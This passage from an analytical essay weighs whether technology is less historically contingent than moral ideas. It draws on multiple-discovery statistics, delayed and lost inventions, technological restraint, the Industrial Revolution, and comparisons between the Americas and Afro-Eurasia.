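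Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, uses these lists to argue for technological determinism. In *What Technology Wants*, he suggests that if we replayed history, much the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He cites a history of the light bulb that names 23 people who made one before Edison. In his view, the light bulb was inevitable, but details such as the filament and the shape of the glass were not. Kelly writes that Ogburn and Thomas combed through scientists' letters and notebooks, which makes their list sound like more of a survey than it was. In an earlier essay, *Progression of the Inevitable*, he concedes that convincing proof would require running history more than once.

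### What chance predicts

Kelly also relies on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others to get 1,546 cases. Simonton compared how many discoveries had two discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The numbers fell off roughly as in a Poisson distribution, which describes how often an unlikely event happens when it has many separate chances to happen. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are interchangeable and the inventions would have happened anyway, whereas Simonton treats it as evidence of chance.

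Suppose that, on average, μ people independently find each possible invention. In a Poisson distribution, the probability that exactly k people find a particular one is

e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

which gives the following shares of all possible inventions.

| | Mean of 1 | Mean of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody finds it | 37% | 5% |
| One person finds it | 37% | 15% |
| Two people find it | 18% | 22% |
| Three or more find it | 8% | 58% |
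| *Single inventors, as a share of inventions found* | *58%* | *16%* |

With a mean of one inventor per possible invention, a historian could find many multiple discoveries, since 42% of the inventions people made would have two or more inventors. Yet people would have missed more than a third of the inventions they could have made. Nobody can list the missed inventions, so the historian would not know how many there were.

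The lists give a rough estimate of μ, the mean number of discoverers per invention. In a Poisson distribution, the number of cases with three discoverers divided by the number with two is μ/3. Ogburn and Thomas's list has about 90 entries with two claimants and 36 with three, so μ is about 1.2, and people would have missed 30% of possible inventions. But the model predicts only about three entries with five or more claimants, and the list has 13. Some of those claims are dubious (the telescope has nine claimants), but some inventions probably also attract far more searchers than others. People would then rarely miss the popular ones and often miss the rest.

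The share of inventions that nobody finds also depends on how long people search. If the mean of 1 covers ten years of searching, 37% of the inventions are still unfound after ten years, but only 0.7% are after fifty years of searching at the same rate. So even with a low mean, people could eventually find nearly every invention if they stay interested. If they lose interest, an invention can go unfound for much longer.

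### Starting from a fixed set

Because Ogburn, Thomas and Merton searched for duplicates, their lists can't show what share of inventions were made more than once. To measure that, researchers have to choose a set of inventions or papers first and then count the duplicates in it. *How common is independent discovery?* (Clancy) collects several attempts to do this for papers and patents, and *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Brian Potter, 2025) does it for famous inventions. The results differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

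| Set | Share with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Scientists' research projects, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Biomedical papers in the PubMed database | under 0.1% |
| US patents, applications from 1996–2012 | at most 0.02% |
| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% to 55% |

The 1966 figure comes from a survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, in which 1.2% of scientists said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. Clancy doubles this because scientists are on average halfway through a project when surveyed. Kelly considers the same survey strong evidence for inevitability, because just over 60% of the scientists had been scooped at some point in their careers. The two figures are consistent, since a scientist with a 2.5% risk on each of 40 projects has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once.

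The protein data are better because they don't depend on memory. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these deposits to identify when two teams had been working on the same protein.

Michaël Bikard looked for "paper twins", pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together inside the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers. His method can detect a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and at least three of the papers citing them together are available in full, so it must miss a great many pairs and is more useful for studying twins than for counting them.

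The patent figure is also low partly because of how the system worked. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first, and the patent office decided between rivals in a proceeding called an interference. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014, while inventors filed millions of successful applications. Inventors who found out they were too late had no reason to apply. Kelly cites a study by Adam Jaffe in which both sides in 45% of interferences had a working model within six months of each other. But people who knew they were years behind were unlikely to start a dispute, so this is weak evidence about inventions in general.

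Potter, who writes a newsletter about construction and technology, selected about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions. He found more than one serious attempt or workable description for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel, for example. The rate of multiple invention didn't clearly change over time or differ much between fields such as chemistry and electronics.

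Many of Potter's cases were judgment calls. He counted Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for something like a transistor, though Lilienfeld almost certainly couldn't have built a working one. He didn't count Thomas Hancock's vulcanized rubber, because Hancock had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. The lower figure of 38% is safer because it leaves out mere descriptions and failed attempts.

Differences in the importance of the discoveries probably explain most of the remaining gap between Potter's figures and the others. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins that two teams had solved got 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest, and the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy calculates that if an author drops a discovery and the chance of somebody else publishing it is 2% to 3% a year, there is a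 54% to 67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. He concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust to such losses, but the smaller lines of work that branch off them are not.

MacAskill's claim is about the trunk, so Potter's figures are the relevant ones. They support him up to a point, but fall far short of showing inevitability. Under the Poisson model, 38% implies a mean of about 0.9, with people missing 41% of comparable inventions, and 55% implies a mean of about 1.4, with people missing 24%. If people kept searching, they would make most of the missed inventions later. Clancy worries more about ideas that look important only in retrospect, because few people are looking for them. Potter's list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, but he didn't calculate a separate rate for them.

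### Inventors who read the same books

Mokyr objected to this kind of evidence because inventors who work independently may still have learned the same science. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately worked out the four-factor formula, which shows whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself, though only two of them used it in their experiments. Kelly considers the formula inevitable, and by 1940 it probably was. But all six teams had learned the same physics, so their agreement shows what would happen if we replayed history from 1939, not from 1500.

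When scientists are cut off from each other for longer, their work becomes less similar. According to Clancy, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% during the First World War, and the topics on which the two sides published grew less similar every year until the war ended. In 1990 a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years. Diaconis had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. These cases show that specialists can miss things for decades, but not that either side would have missed anything as basic as calculus.

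Some much older inventions may have arisen only once, though farming and writing began separately in several places, including on continents that had no contact. Gunpowder seems to have spread from China alone, and nearly every alphabet now in use descends from one that Semitic speakers devised in or near Egypt almost 4,000 years ago. Ogburn thought the wheel probably had a single origin too, but archaeologists still argue about where.

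This is weaker evidence against Kelly than it seems. Suppose somebody in the connected parts of Asia, Europe and Africa would come up with a certain invention about once every 2,000 years, and news of it would reach everybody within 500. The chance of a second independent invention before the news arrives is only 22%, so most such inventions would have a single origin, even though the chance that nobody would make one in 10,000 years is under 1%. Such an invention would be very likely to come eventually, but it could easily come a thousand years later than it did.

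### The same test for moral ideas

Moral ideas have multiple discoverers too. The best-known example is the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Versions of it appear in the *Mahabharata*, in the work of the Greek orator Isocrates, and in the teachings of Confucius, the Jewish sage Hillel and Jesus. By Ogburn and Thomas's standard, the rule is a multiple discovery with at least five claimants.

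The Golden Rule may have only three or four separate origins, since Hillel and Jesus drew on the same Jewish scriptures and Greece had long been in contact with the Near East. The versions also differ. Most of the early ones say only what people should not do to others, and Isocrates put his into a speech in which a king tells his subjects how to behave. None of them specifies who counts as "others", and people have recited the rule for centuries while keeping slaves. But Edison's light bulb also differed from Swan's. If we ignore such differences for light bulbs, we should ignore them for moral rules too.

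The Mohists, whose school began with the philosopher Mozi in fifth-century BCE China, are a more striking case. They argued that wars and feuds arise because people care about their own families and states at the expense of everyone else's, and that people should show equal concern for both. They judged a custom by whether it made people in general richer, more numerous and better governed. On those grounds they condemned wars of aggression, expensive funerals and lavish musical performances. More than two thousand years later in England, Jeremy Bentham judged laws by their effects on everyone's happiness, the core idea of utilitarianism. He almost certainly didn't get it from Mozi. James Legge translated Mozi's chapters on impartial concern into English in 1861, nearly thirty years after Bentham died.

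Unlike Bentham, who cared about pleasure and pain, the Mohists cared about wealth, population and order, and they thought that Heaven wanted people to be impartial. But both schools judged every custom by its consequences and refused to favour their own side, which seems at least as close a match as many on the 1922 list. Utilitarianism also had several European authors. Francis Hutcheson wrote of the greatest happiness for the greatest numbers in 1725, and Cesare Beccaria used a similar phrase in 1764. These don't count as separate cases, because Bentham said he had found the phrase in either Beccaria or Joseph Priestley.

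Opposition to slavery also goes back a long way. Aristotle answered people who thought slavery was contrary to nature, and in the fourth century CE the bishop Gregory of Nyssa attacked slave ownership itself. So moral ideas may well recur about as often as inventions do. Nobody seems to have tested this with Potter's method, which would mean first listing important moral ideas and then looking for other people who had them. This would be difficult, because most surviving texts come from a small literate elite.

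Even a careful count of independent inventions would tend to make moral ideas look easier to reinvent than machines. Once a useful machine has spread, nobody has a reason to invent it again, whereas people can still come up with a moral idea that others rejected or forgot. Suppose a machine and a moral idea are each likely to occur to somebody about once every 500 years. If the machine spreads at once and nobody adopts the moral idea for 2,500 years, historians will find one inventor for the machine and about five for the idea. The Mohists rivalled the Confucians for some two centuries, then faded after China's unification in 221 BCE. If their doctrine had spread as widely as gunpowder, Bentham would have learned it from others instead of developing a similar one independently.

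Votes for women show how long it can take for an idea to be adopted. The Marquis de Condorcet argued for them in 1790, Olympe de Gouges demanded equal political rights for women in 1791, and Mary Wollstonecraft hinted in 1792 that women should have representatives in government. These dates are as close together as those in most clusters of inventions because, as with inventions, the people involved were responding to the same circumstances, in this case the French Revolution. But New Zealand didn't let women vote in national elections until 1893, France until 1944, and Switzerland until 1971. Paris, by contrast, had a telephone exchange within about three years of Bell's patent. The comparison is a little unfair, because a telephone exchange needs only a few willing customers, while votes for women need the consent of the men who already have the vote.

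## Technologies that came late, disappeared or were refused

Lists of multiple discoveries leave out devices that nobody thought of for a thousand years after they became possible, as well as devices that people gave up or decided not to build. There are many such cases, and they are the first place to look for evidence that technology is as contingent as morality. What they show depends on whether the technology was late or permanently absent.

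### Possible long before anyone built them

Weavers make cloth by passing a shuttle, which carries the crosswise thread, between the lengthwise threads of a loom. For most of history they passed it from hand to hand. In 1733 John Kay of Lancashire put a wooden box at each side of the loom to catch the shuttle, and added a string that jerked it across at high speed. The historian Anton Howes, in *Is innovation in human nature?*, calls this his favourite example of an invention that could have come centuries earlier. It required no science or new materials, and wool had been England's main industry since the Middle Ages. Kay gained little from it, because competitors pirated his patent and angry weavers drove him to France. According to an 1828 account cited in Economic Historian's *A Myth of Machines*, each weaver with the new shuttle came to need as much yarn as five to eight people could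 spin. In the traditional story, the resulting shortage of yarn led to the spinning machines of the Industrial Revolution.

Kay's boxes suit a horizontal loom with a swinging frame for the shuttle to run along, and European weavers adopted such looms only around the eleventh century. Devereaux (2022) notes in *Collections* that the Romans generally used an upright loom with hanging threads. So the delay in Europe was probably closer to 700 years, which is still long for a device made of wood and string. Howes quotes a Victorian inventor who exaggerated the delay, saying that weavers had gone five thousand years without improving the operation.

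People invented good systems for long-distance signalling and then forgot them. In *Or, Why wasn't the Telegraph Invented Earlier?*, Howes describes a Greek method from the second century BC that used two groups of up to five torches. The number of torches in one group gave a letter's row on an agreed grid and the number in the other gave its column, so signallers could spell out any message. By the late Middle Ages, Europeans had gone back to beacons that could send only a prearranged warning. Nobody built a large network of mechanical telegraphs until Claude Chappe did in France in the 1790s.

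Cost may explain part of this. Observers more than about a kilometre away can't distinguish torches set a metre apart, so the Romans put their signal stations roughly 2 km apart. At that spacing, a 720 km line, the length of one Byzantine beacon chain, would have needed about 360 stations. But cost can't explain the absence of the heliograph, which flashes sunlight from a mirror. Nineteenth-century soldiers could read one from 80 km away without a telescope, so ten stations would have covered the same distance in clear weather. Suitable mirrors had existed for thousands of years, but people seem to have started signalling this way only after 1821, when Carl Friedrich Gauss made a device for aiming sunlight at distant points.

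Howes thinks the main obstacle was a shortage of inventors. At a conference he attended, hundreds of people wore name tags that kept flipping over to the blank side, and only one thought to write their name on both sides. If so few people think to invent, even easy inventions can take a very long time. Growth in the number of inventors would also explain why delays have become shorter. If a device would occur to somebody about once every 1,000 years, a hundredfold increase in inventors cuts the average wait to ten years.

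Penicillin fits this pattern. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. The eleven-year delay was terrible, but it was much shorter than a millennium.

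### Could the Romans have built a steam engine?

In the first century, Hero of Alexandria described a ball that steam could spin. Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used piston engine in 1712. MacAskill left open whether ancient metalwork was good enough to build such an engine sooner.

Newcomen's engine let steam into a cylinder under a piston and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. Devereaux, a historian of Rome, argues that the Romans couldn't have built this without developing whole new techniques. Europeans could make good cylinders because they had spent three centuries trying to make better cannon. Casting every part in bronze instead would have caused other problems, he says.

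But metal may not have been the main obstacle. The earliest Newcomen engines had brass cylinders, and their steam was only slightly above atmospheric pressure. Simpler engines had no piston at all. Howes, in *The origins of the steam engine*, describes one from 1653 in which a sealed vessel of steam sucked up water as it cooled. People in England were still using an improved version in the 1790s to raise water for waterwheels. The principle goes back to an experiment by Philo of Byzantium in the third century BC. In *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?*, Howes notes that in 1615, decades before anybody showed that air has weight, the French engineer Salomon de Caus published a design for a solar-powered fountain that worked by heating and cooling. He therefore doubts that the steam engine depended on the scientific discoveries of the seventeenth century.

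Devereaux has a stronger argument about fuel. Newcomen's engine wasted so much fuel that it made sense only at a coal mine, where coal was almost free and miners needed to pump out water. Britain had deep coal mines because it had cut down most of its forests and then used up the coal near the surface. The Romans burned mainly wood. They could perhaps have built a crude engine, but they would have had little use for it, so the steam engine's delay of more than 1,600 years was much less accidental than the heliograph's.

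### Technologies that people lost

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had one of the simplest toolkits ever recorded. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but they seem to have stopped doing both some 3,000 to 4,000 years ago.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004) explained this with a model of imperfect copying. Everyone tries to learn a skill from the best practitioner. Most learners fall short by an amount close to α, but their results vary, with a spread of β, and occasionally somebody surpasses the teacher. In a population of N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

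−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

which is positive only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, about 620 people are enough to keep a skill going. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one, even though nobody wanted to give it up.

Critics doubt Henrich's explanation. Dwight Read (2006) argued that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on environmental risk than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) questioned both the model's assumptions and the archaeological evidence for an effect of population size. Tasmanians may simply have found seals and other fatty foods more worth the effort than fish. Under either explanation the loss was local, because people on the mainland kept making bone tools and catching fish. The whole world could lose a technology in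 the way Henrich describes only if people everywhere split into small groups that stayed isolated for a long time.

The other famous example of a lost technology is the gun in Japan. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then went back to the sword for more than two centuries, largely because its warrior class was big, proud and attached to swords. If he is right, a society's values led it to give up one of the most useful weapons in the world.

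Later historians have found many more guns than Perrin's account suggests. David Howell (2009) described guns as common in the countryside, where farmers used them against animals that ate their crops. The Tokugawa government restricted gunmaking and licensed ownership, and lords kept guns in their armouries. The main change was that guns stopped improving, and the obvious reason is that Japan had no major war between 1638 and the 1860s. The arrival of American warships in 1853 showed how far Japan had fallen behind, and it rearmed within a generation. So values may have affected how fast guns developed in one isolated country, but they didn't keep guns out of Japan or the rest of the world.

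### The wrong keyboard and the wrong reactor

In Arthur's model, an inferior technology can win if it gets an early lead. The economist Paul David (1985) made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of this. Typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the machines that typists could use. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to the Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within about ten days of full-time work.

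Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990) replied that August Dvorak, who designed the layout, had probably run the Navy's tests himself. They preferred a 1956 government study in which ten typists practised on the Dvorak layout for four hours a day and needed more than 25 days to regain their old speed. The typists then improved less with further training than a group that had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case, but showing that QWERTY is no worse would not settle whether a different layout could have won.

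Robin Cowan (1990) studied why most nuclear power stations use ordinary water, which both cools the reactor and slows down the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The US Navy chose this design for submarines, and the government adapted it for its first large civilian power station because the design was ready. American manufacturers sold early plants at a loss to establish the market. Cowan argued that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better for generating electricity if they had received the same early investment.

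Britain invested heavily in gas-cooled reactors, with discouraging results. Work on the Dungeness B reactor started in 1965, but it produced no electricity until 1983. Britain later built a light-water reactor. By then engineers had decades of experience with light water, so Britain's record isn't a fair test of what gas-cooled designs could have become. But both kinds of reactor split uranium to boil water, and a world that had chosen gas-cooled reactors would still have had nuclear power.

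Some technological lock-ins are temporary. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, suggests in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that early funding and computer hardware favoured AI systems based on explicit symbols and rules, which may have delayed neural networks by decades. But Maas concedes elsewhere that this wasn't a permanent lock-in. Neural networks were so much better for many purposes that researchers eventually switched.

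### Technologies that people refused

Maas has also collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, held back from or abandoned a technology. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological "death dust" weapons, and Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb was never carried out. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

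His most impressive figure is that states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. Sweden worked toward a bomb for years before giving up in the 1960s. South Africa built six and then dismantled them. These decisions show that governments can turn down a powerful weapon, and that the number of nuclear states could easily have been different. They are much weaker evidence about whether the world would have had nuclear weapons at all. If 35 programs each had an independent 75% chance of ending without a bomb, the probability that none would produce one would be about 1 in 24,000. The programs weren't independent, since many governments wanted a bomb because a rival had one.

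Maas thinks people underestimate how common technological restraint has been. Unbuilt technologies get little attention, and people who do hear of them tend to assume they would never have worked. Grace makes a similar point with examples of technologies slowed by concerns about safety or ethics. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Most countries have held back from human cloning and the genetic modification of babies without needing an explicit agreement to do so.

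The usual reply is that restraint lasts only where a substitute exists or the advantage is small. Many of the cases fit. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes the cloning ban's success to very low demand, and notes that the Vietnam-era weather control that governments later banned was unreliable. He finds that bans tend to work when few people want the technology, when it needs large and visible facilities, or when one body makes and enforces the decision, though he adds that "none of the bans have been watertight."

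The reply can become true by definition. If we treat the fact that nobody pursued a technology as proof that its advantage was small, no case could count against the reply. A proper test would use documents from before each decision to estimate what the technology was worth and how good the alternatives were. The people making the estimates shouldn't know what happened next. If the reply is right, restraint should have ended sooner for technologies with a larger estimated advantage over the alternatives.

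Nobody seems to have done this, but AI Impacts has begun to estimate the values. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Estimated value | Substitute | Restraint so far |
|---|---|---|---|
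| Nuclear power | $1–10 billion a year, plus 1,000–10,000 lives | Other power stations | Some countries only |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines | $1–10 trillion in all | Ordinary trials, which took longer | No trial until after several vaccines had approval |
| Geoengineering to cool the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Cutting emissions | No large-scale use |

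Geoengineering is the hardest of these for the reply to explain. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts its cost at only $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit, and says that scientists and activists have effectively prevented the necessary experiments. But it also notes that no single company or government would capture most of the benefit, so the incentive to pursue it may be far smaller. The restraint may also be fragile, since the costs of warming are still growing and the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold within two years after a prominent journal editor broke the taboo in 2006. We can't infer from a few decades of restraint whether people would hold back for centuries.

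### The causes of the Industrial Revolution

If the Industrial Revolution might never have happened, most of the machines that followed it might never have existed. The Industrial Revolution is also a very poor source of statistics because, as Devereaux notes, industry developed largely in one place and spread from there, while people developed farming independently in many places.

Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) explains this by prices. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it paid to replace workers with machines that burned coal. Allen calculated that a spinning jenny, a hand-powered machine that spun several threads at once, would have earned its owner about 38% a year in England, 2.5% in France and less than nothing in India. On this account, the French and Indians passed up the jenny because it wasn't worth buying, not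 because they lacked curiosity or ambition. Engineers then improved the early machines until they were profitable in other countries too. Newcomen's steam engines burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour, while the best engines of the mid-nineteenth century needed only two or three.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), Mokyr uses culture to explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Europe. He argues that educated Europeans came to believe that people could and should use knowledge of nature to improve their lives. They shared their findings by letter across the continent, and a thinker who offended one ruler could move to another's territory. Britain also had skilled craftsmen who could turn ideas into working machines.

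Each account has trouble with some of the evidence. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider (2019) found that the hand spinners whom the jenny replaced earned very little, which undermines Allen's best example. High wages and cheap coal also can't explain the timing of Kay's shuttle, which didn't need coal and could have saved labour centuries earlier. The culture Mokyr describes existed in much of Europe, but early industry clustered near coal. Alan Fernihough and Kevin O'Rourke estimated that access to coal accounts for at least 60% of the growth of European city populations between 1750 and 1900. That is strong evidence about where industry grew, but it doesn't show that coal would have produced industry without people who were keen to experiment. China had used coal for many centuries without industrializing. Both conditions were probably necessary.

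If Allen is mostly right, the timing of industry depended on geology and trade, and technology could still be less contingent than values. If Mokyr is mostly right, technology is as contingent as one particular set of values, a culture of improvement. That is different from being as contingent as values in general, because such a culture has to arise only once, in one place, and last long enough for industry to spread. If the chance of that were 2% in any century, the chance of still having no industry would be 82% after 1,000 years but only 13% after 10,000. Such a world would very probably industrialize eventually, but nobody could predict the date to within several thousand years.

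The same reasoning applies to abolition, but industrialization and abolition may have spread differently. A country that rejected industry fell behind its rivals, while a country that kept slavery often didn't until Britain put pressure on it. On Mokyr's account, this difference is better evidence than any difference in how the two began that moral change is more contingent than technological change.

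### What ancient cases can tell us

A defender of technological inevitability might set aside everything before 1750, on the grounds that technology now develops differently. The economist Robert Heilbroner took roughly this view, arguing that technical change follows a more regular path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome. Maas (2026), in *No True Scotland*, objects that people use such distinctions to dismiss awkward cases. He considers several criteria for calling a society properly "technological", such as its monuments, its treatment of its people and its contribution to the Industrial Revolution, and finds none satisfactory.

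The last of these, though the most tempting, depends on what caused the Industrial Revolution. If coal caused it, the relevant choices are about mining. If printing did, they are about how societies recorded and shared ideas. If a culture of improvement did, a society's earlier tools may hardly matter. Since historians don't agree on the cause, Maas wants to include every case and weigh each on its merits. He adds that slow change can even be an advantage, because historians can observe the effects of one invention before the next arrives.

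Maas is right that ancient cases are evidence about which technologies are possible and how long people can overlook them. These cases are weaker evidence about delays today, because there are now far more inventors. MacAskill already allows for this by accepting much longer delays before the Industrial Revolution than after it.

Most of these cases come from people who were looking for surprises. The writer Étienne Fortier-Dubois's historical tech tree, which he describes in the magazine Asterisk, is closer to a general record. It links more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, through over 1,700 connections. It includes some striking delays. The hourglass, for example, seems to have come after the mechanical clock. The earliest evidence of one is an Italian painting from 1338, though water clocks are at least 3,500 years old and glassblowing about 2,000.

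In principle, somebody could use the tree to measure how long after its last requirement each invention appeared, which would give a typical delay as well as the famous extremes. But the links mix requirements with inspirations. Thomas Edison's movie camera probably owes something to Étienne-Jules Marey's "photographic gun", whose revolving mechanism goes back through an astronomer's camera to the Colt revolver, but inventing cinema didn't require a revolver. The tree also has only about 1.1 links per technology, so many links must be missing, and it usually shows only the first of several independent inventions. It leaves out moral and political ideas, and nobody seems to have built a similar tree for those.

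### Late for everyone or missing for good

The late inventions all arrived eventually, so they can only be evidence that the timing of invention is contingent. But their long delays suggest that people have yet to invent other useful devices.

Tasmania's bone tools and Japan's neglected guns are also cases of timing for the world as a whole, because other people kept both technologies and eventually reintroduced them. But the Tasmanians went without bone tools for thousands of years and might have done so indefinitely. QWERTY and the light-water reactor are cases of outcome contingency, though only in the choice between close substitutes. The refused technologies come closest to showing that an important technology might never arrive, but most of them are either available somewhere or too recent to judge.

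The remaining case is the Industrial Revolution, the only one in which an accident could have prevented thousands of important technologies at once. Even there, as with abolition, the evidence supports a long delay rather than a permanent absence.

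## The Americas and Afro-Eurasia as two separate histories

The Americas and Afro-Eurasia (Africa, Europe and Asia) are the closest thing we have to Gould's replayed tape, because their societies had developed separately since before anyone farmed. Inventors in London and Paris could read the same books, and campaigners against slavery could copy each other's pamphlets, but people in ancient Mexico and Mesopotamia had no way to learn from each other.

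People reached the Americas from northeast Asia at least 15,000 years ago, and footprints in New Mexico suggest that some arrived more than 20,000 years ago. Rising seas covered the land bridge between Siberia and Alaska about 11,000 years ago. The first Americans brought stone tools, fire, sewn clothing and probably dogs, but no crops, herds, metal or writing. They also brought languages, stories and religious ideas.

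The separation wasn't complete. People kept crossing the Bering Strait, and the bow and arrow probably spread south from the Arctic within the last 5,000 years. Norse settlers were cutting wood in Newfoundland in 1021. DNA from Pacific islands suggests that Polynesians met South Americans around 1200, and Polynesians were growing the American sweet potato long before Columbus. But people in the Americas had been farming, writing and building cities for more than a thousand years before the Norse and Polynesian visits.

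Two histories provide only two tests of how likely a development was. Someone who initially considers every probability from 0% to 100% equally plausible should estimate the development's probability at 75% after seeing it happen in both hemispheres, and at 50% after seeing it in only one. The evidence that farming was likely is stronger, because it began separately in about a dozen regions, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020).

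### What each side invented

The dates below are approximate, and new finds often push them back.

| | Afro-Eurasia | The Americas |
|---|---|---|
| First domesticated crops | 8500 BCE (Near East) | 8000 BCE (Mexico) |
| Irrigation canals | 6000 BCE (Mesopotamia) | 3400 BCE (Peru) |
| Smelted copper | 5000 BCE (Balkans) | 700 BCE (Andes) |
| Cities | 3500 BCE (Mesopotamia) | 2600 BCE (Peru) |
| Writing | 3300 BCE (Mesopotamia) | 300 BCE or earlier (Mexico) |
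| A sign for zero | 300 BCE (Babylonia) | 4th century CE or earlier (Maya) |
| Large draft animals | 4000 BCE | None |
| Wheeled vehicles | 3500 BCE | None |
| Smelted iron | Common from 1200 BCE | None |

Where both sides have a date, the Americas came later by about 500 to more than 4,000 years. A list like this favours Afro-Eurasia, though, because it starts from things that Europeans had in 1492. Mesoamericans (the peoples of Mexico and northern Central America) were making rubber balls by about 1600 BCE, while Europeans had no rubber. Inca officials kept accounts on knotted cords called quipus.

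The lack of iron in the Americas is weak evidence that people there would never have made it. In Afro-Eurasia, iron became common about 3,800 years after people first smelted copper. At that pace, Andean smiths would have reached the same point around 3100 CE. The archaeologist Heather Lechtman has also argued that these smiths cared more about colour and status than about hard edges. For example, they alloyed gold with copper and then removed copper from the surface so that the object looked like solid gold. If she is right, values helped shape technology in the Andes.

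### Wheels without carts

In 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, according to AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, has used the society he found there to argue for technological determinism, in a passage Drago quotes at length in *Technocalvinism*. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation and terraced fields, street grids around public plazas, the number zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials and professional armies. Mechanize's founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever people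 choose.

The comparison should be between hemispheres rather than with Spain alone, because Spaniards learned to use zero from the Arabs, who had learned it from India. The order of invention differed between the hemispheres. Afro-Eurasians smelted copper long before they had cities, while Peruvians had cities almost 2,000 years before anyone in the Andes smelted copper. Four of the ten similarities are political institutions, so if the list is good evidence that technology was inevitable, it is equally good evidence that kings and nobles were, which would leave no asymmetry.

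Drago's main counterexample is the wheel. Mesoamericans made small clay animals on wheels, so they understood the principle, but they never built carts. Drago doesn't accept the usual explanation, that they had no animals to pull them, because people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows. The Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart, but used them only to carry loads. The Maya even built raised, paved roads, one over sixty miles long. Drago concludes that either societies have some choice about which technologies to pursue or they don't always invent the best one.

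The explanation from animals and terrain is stronger than he allows. Macmillan's *Trade and Technology* notes that Mesoamerica had no large animals like horses or oxen. The Inca had llamas, which are far weaker than oxen, and their roads climbed steep slopes by stairways. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, stood on an island in a lake, where a canoe could move much more than a handcart. The historian Richard Bulliet showed in *The Camel and the Wheel* (1975) that much of the Middle East even gave up wheeled vehicles for over a thousand years, because camels were cheaper. And Europeans had carts for more than 4,000 years before wheelbarrows became common in Europe around 1200, so it isn't very surprising that Mesoamericans didn't develop them either.

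But Mesoamericans didn't need draft animals to use a potter's wheel, and the roads of Yucatán were flat enough for handcarts. They seem to have simply overlooked both devices, just as Europeans wove for centuries before John Kay invented the flying shuttle.

Drago expects determinists to reply that the wheel would have come eventually, and he objects that this is unfalsifiable. He is right that the cars in Mexico City today are evidence of copying, not independent invention. But the claim that an isolated Mexico would have built carts within another few thousand years is still meaningful, even though the conquest prevented anyone from testing it.

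The shortage of animals may itself have been an accident. Horses and camels evolved in North America and died out there around the end of the last ice age, at about the same time as MacAskill's glyptodonts. Researchers still disagree about how much hunters contributed. If hunting was decisive, some of the technology missing from the Americas in 1492 was missing because of what a few bands of people hunted more than 10,000 years earlier. MacAskill would probably say that other hunters would have wiped the animals out anyway, but people on the Eurasian steppe hunted horses for tens of thousands of years without doing so, and eventually tamed them.

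### Kings, slaves and sacrifices

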